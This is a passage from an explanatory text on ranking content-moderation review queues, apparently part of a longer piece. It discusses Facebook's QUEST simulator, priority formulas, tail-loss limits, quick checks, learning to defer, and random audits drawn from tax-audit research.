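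A separate team can also become overloaded. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook used to test changes to its review queues. In one example, moving a queue to a different group of reviewers raised the share of reviewers' time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to reach a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

Makhijani and colleagues also compared a strict ranking with a percentage split. They sorted posts into three groups, here called X, Y and Z, with most of the high-value reviews in X and Z. Under the strict ranking, reviewers finished X before starting Y, and Y before starting Z. Under the split, 60% of reviews went to X and Z together, with X first, and 40% went to Y. When reviewers were scarce, the strict ranking achieved more because most of the effort went to X. With more reviewers, the split did better because they could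 start Z before finishing Y, which partly corrected the strict ranking's mistake of putting Y ahead of Z.

Strict rankings can also leave some posts waiting far too long. For queues that contain urgent reports, Facebook's researchers proposed the formula

priority = probability of escalation + α × commit(t),

where commit(t) increases with the time t that a post has waited. Suppose, for illustration, that commit(t) is the fraction of a 24-hour deadline that has passed. A new post with a 60% chance of escalation scores 0.6, and a post with a 10% chance that has waited 12 hours scores 0.1 + 0.5α. The new post goes first if α is below 1, and the older one goes first if α is above 1.

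In the simulations, raising α made escalated posts wait longer, but fewer posts missed their deadlines. Managers can use these results to compare values of α, but they still have to decide how many missed deadlines they would need to prevent to justify delaying an escalated post by an hour. The chance of escalation is also only a rough substitute for severity.

Another formula in the same paper combines reach with sensitive topics, such as health and elections. With one topic, it is

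priority = predicted views × the larger of 1 and w × p,

where p is the probability that the post is about the topic and w is the topic's weight. With a weight of 4, a post with a 50% chance of being about health ranks as if it had twice as many views. A post with a 20% chance gets no boost, because 4 × 0.2 is less than 1. The simulations suggested that a weight of about 4 would achieve at least half of the possible gain in coverage of sensitive topics with only a modest fall in overall coverage. As with the forty cases, a moderate adjustment captured much of the benefit. The published graphs use simulated data and hide the true scales, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

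### A limit on tail loss

Managers can also set a limit on how bad the worst outcomes may be, then minimise expected loss within it. Suppose the tail average of the queue's total loss, over the worst 5% of outcomes, must not exceed 1,000. The expected order breaks this limit, with a tail average of about 1,270. Checking seven A cases in place of seven C cases meets the limit with the smallest increase in expected loss. It lowers the tail average to about 930 and still prevents 424 units of expected loss.

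By this measure, the mixed order is safer, with a tail average of about 400 compared with about 680 for the worst-case order. The worst-case order leaves so many B and C cases to go wrong that its ordinary bad batches produce large losses. It has the lower tail average only if managers look at roughly the worst 2% of outcomes or less.

This kind of limit makes the number of reviews for grave cases depend on how much danger is in the queue, and it can also reveal a shortage of reviewers. No choice of twenty reviews brings the tail average much below 400, so managers who want it below 300 need more capacity or a different way to prevent the losses.

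The main weakness is that nobody may notice when the limit is broken. If D's true chance of harm were 0.3% instead of the estimated 0.01%, the mixed order's tail average would be about 6,200, but managers using the estimate would still calculate 400. They would make a similar mistake if they treated cases with a common cause as independent.

### A quick check before a full review

A quick check can show which grave cases deserve a full review. Suppose it takes a tenth as long as a full review and flags 90% of the cases that would go wrong, along with 10% of the others. The team uses it on all ten A cases and fully reviews those it flags, about 1.1 on average. The checks and reviews together take as long as 2.1 full reviews, which leaves enough time for all ten B cases and about eight C cases.

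On average, the team prevents about 533 units of loss and leaves a 1.1% chance of a large loss. This is better than the expected order on both measures. Compared with the mixed order, it prevents far more expected loss, but the chance of a large loss is one percentage point higher.

Type D isn't worth checking even when the checks are this quick. Quick checks on all ten D cases, plus full reviews of the false alarms, would take as long as two full reviews and prevent 9 units, while two more reviews of C cases would prevent 36.

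These gains depend on how many harmful cases the quick check catches. If it flags only half of the harmful A cases, the team prevents about 493 units and the chance of a large loss rises to 5.0%.

Social networks use software to check posts first. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that could remove posts it rated nearly certain to break the rules and rank the less certain ones for reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the usual method as two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness. Software removes posts above the upper threshold and keeps those below the lower one, and people review the rest.

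Lykouris and Weng criticise this method for using only the average score. Suppose a positive score is the harm from keeping a post and a negative score is the harm from wrongly removing it. Posts of one kind score +1 or −1 with equal probability, so their average is zero and they look borderline. Posts of a second kind have a 20% chance of scoring +20 and an 80% chance of scoring −10, so their average is −4. If the thresholds are −2 and +2, people review only the first kind. Reviewing a post of that kind prevents an average loss of 0.5, while reviewing one of the second kind would prevent an average loss of 4.

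Fixed thresholds also don't account for how busy reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng instead weigh the expected loss from relying on the software against the delay that another review would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

Under Meta's current rule, last updated in November 2024, software also handles the clear cases first, and people review posts whose language or context makes them hard to judge. Meta names three factors that decide the order of those posts (severity, speed of spread and likelihood of breaking the rules) but not their weights, so outsiders can't tell how it would rank an unlikely catastrophe against a probable minor harm. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes an additional review that some prominent content gets because the main system sometimes marks harmless posts for removal.

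How much of the software's output people should recheck depends partly on how reliable the software is. The British regulator Ofcom has proposed guidance for platforms that match uploads against known images to detect intimate images shared without consent. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* would have human moderators review an "appropriate proportion" of the matches. Platforms would set that proportion by considering the reliability of the matching, the potential severity of the harm and the impact of a wrong decision.

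### Random checks of low-ranked cases

All of these rules can fail if the probabilities are wrong, and a team learns little about cases it never checks. It can correct its estimates by reviewing a few low-ranked cases chosen at random. If a team using the expected order replaces two C reviews with random picks from types A and D, it prevents 25 fewer units of loss per batch on average, a reduction of about 5%.

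Henderson, Chugg and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), using American tax audits from 2006 to 2014. For each year, their program chose 600 tax returns from more than 10,000 and estimated the average underpayment across the full set. It chose at random for the first two years to collect initial training data.

| How the program chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates (standard deviation) |
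|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Chance of audit rises with prediction | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing about a tenth of the returns at random reduced the average error by more than half. The program found slightly less underpaid tax, but the difference could have been due to chance.

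The third method, developed by Henderson and colleagues, gives returns with a higher predicted underpayment a higher chance of selection, then corrects the estimate for the unequal chances. For example, a return that had a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as fifty returns. The estimates are right on average, but any single one can be far off. A tax agency that must publish unbiased figures may prefer this method, while a review team that needs a dependable estimate every month might do better to accept a small bias.

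Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. When the program chose every return at random, 53% of audits found less than $200 of underpaid tax, compared with 37% when it always chose those with the highest predictions.

Random checks are much better at correcting estimates for fairly common harms than for very rare ones. In the forty-case example, the two random picks would include one A case and one D case on average. Over a hundred batches, the team would have a 63% chance of finding at least one harmful A case, but only a 1% chance of finding a harmful D case.

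Lykouris and Weng's algorithm selects posts for extra review when it has too little evidence about that kind of post to decide whether to keep or remove it, and a wrong decision could be costly. It sends these posts to a priority queue that holds only one post at a time, so learning never takes up much of the reviewers' capacity. They argue that permanently reserving staff to label posts is less efficient because it can't adjust to changes in the number of posts.

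Targeted checks work well for resolving uncertainty that the software can measure. Random checks can also find harmful cases that the software rates as safe with high confidence, and they make it harder for an opponent to find a channel that nobody checks.
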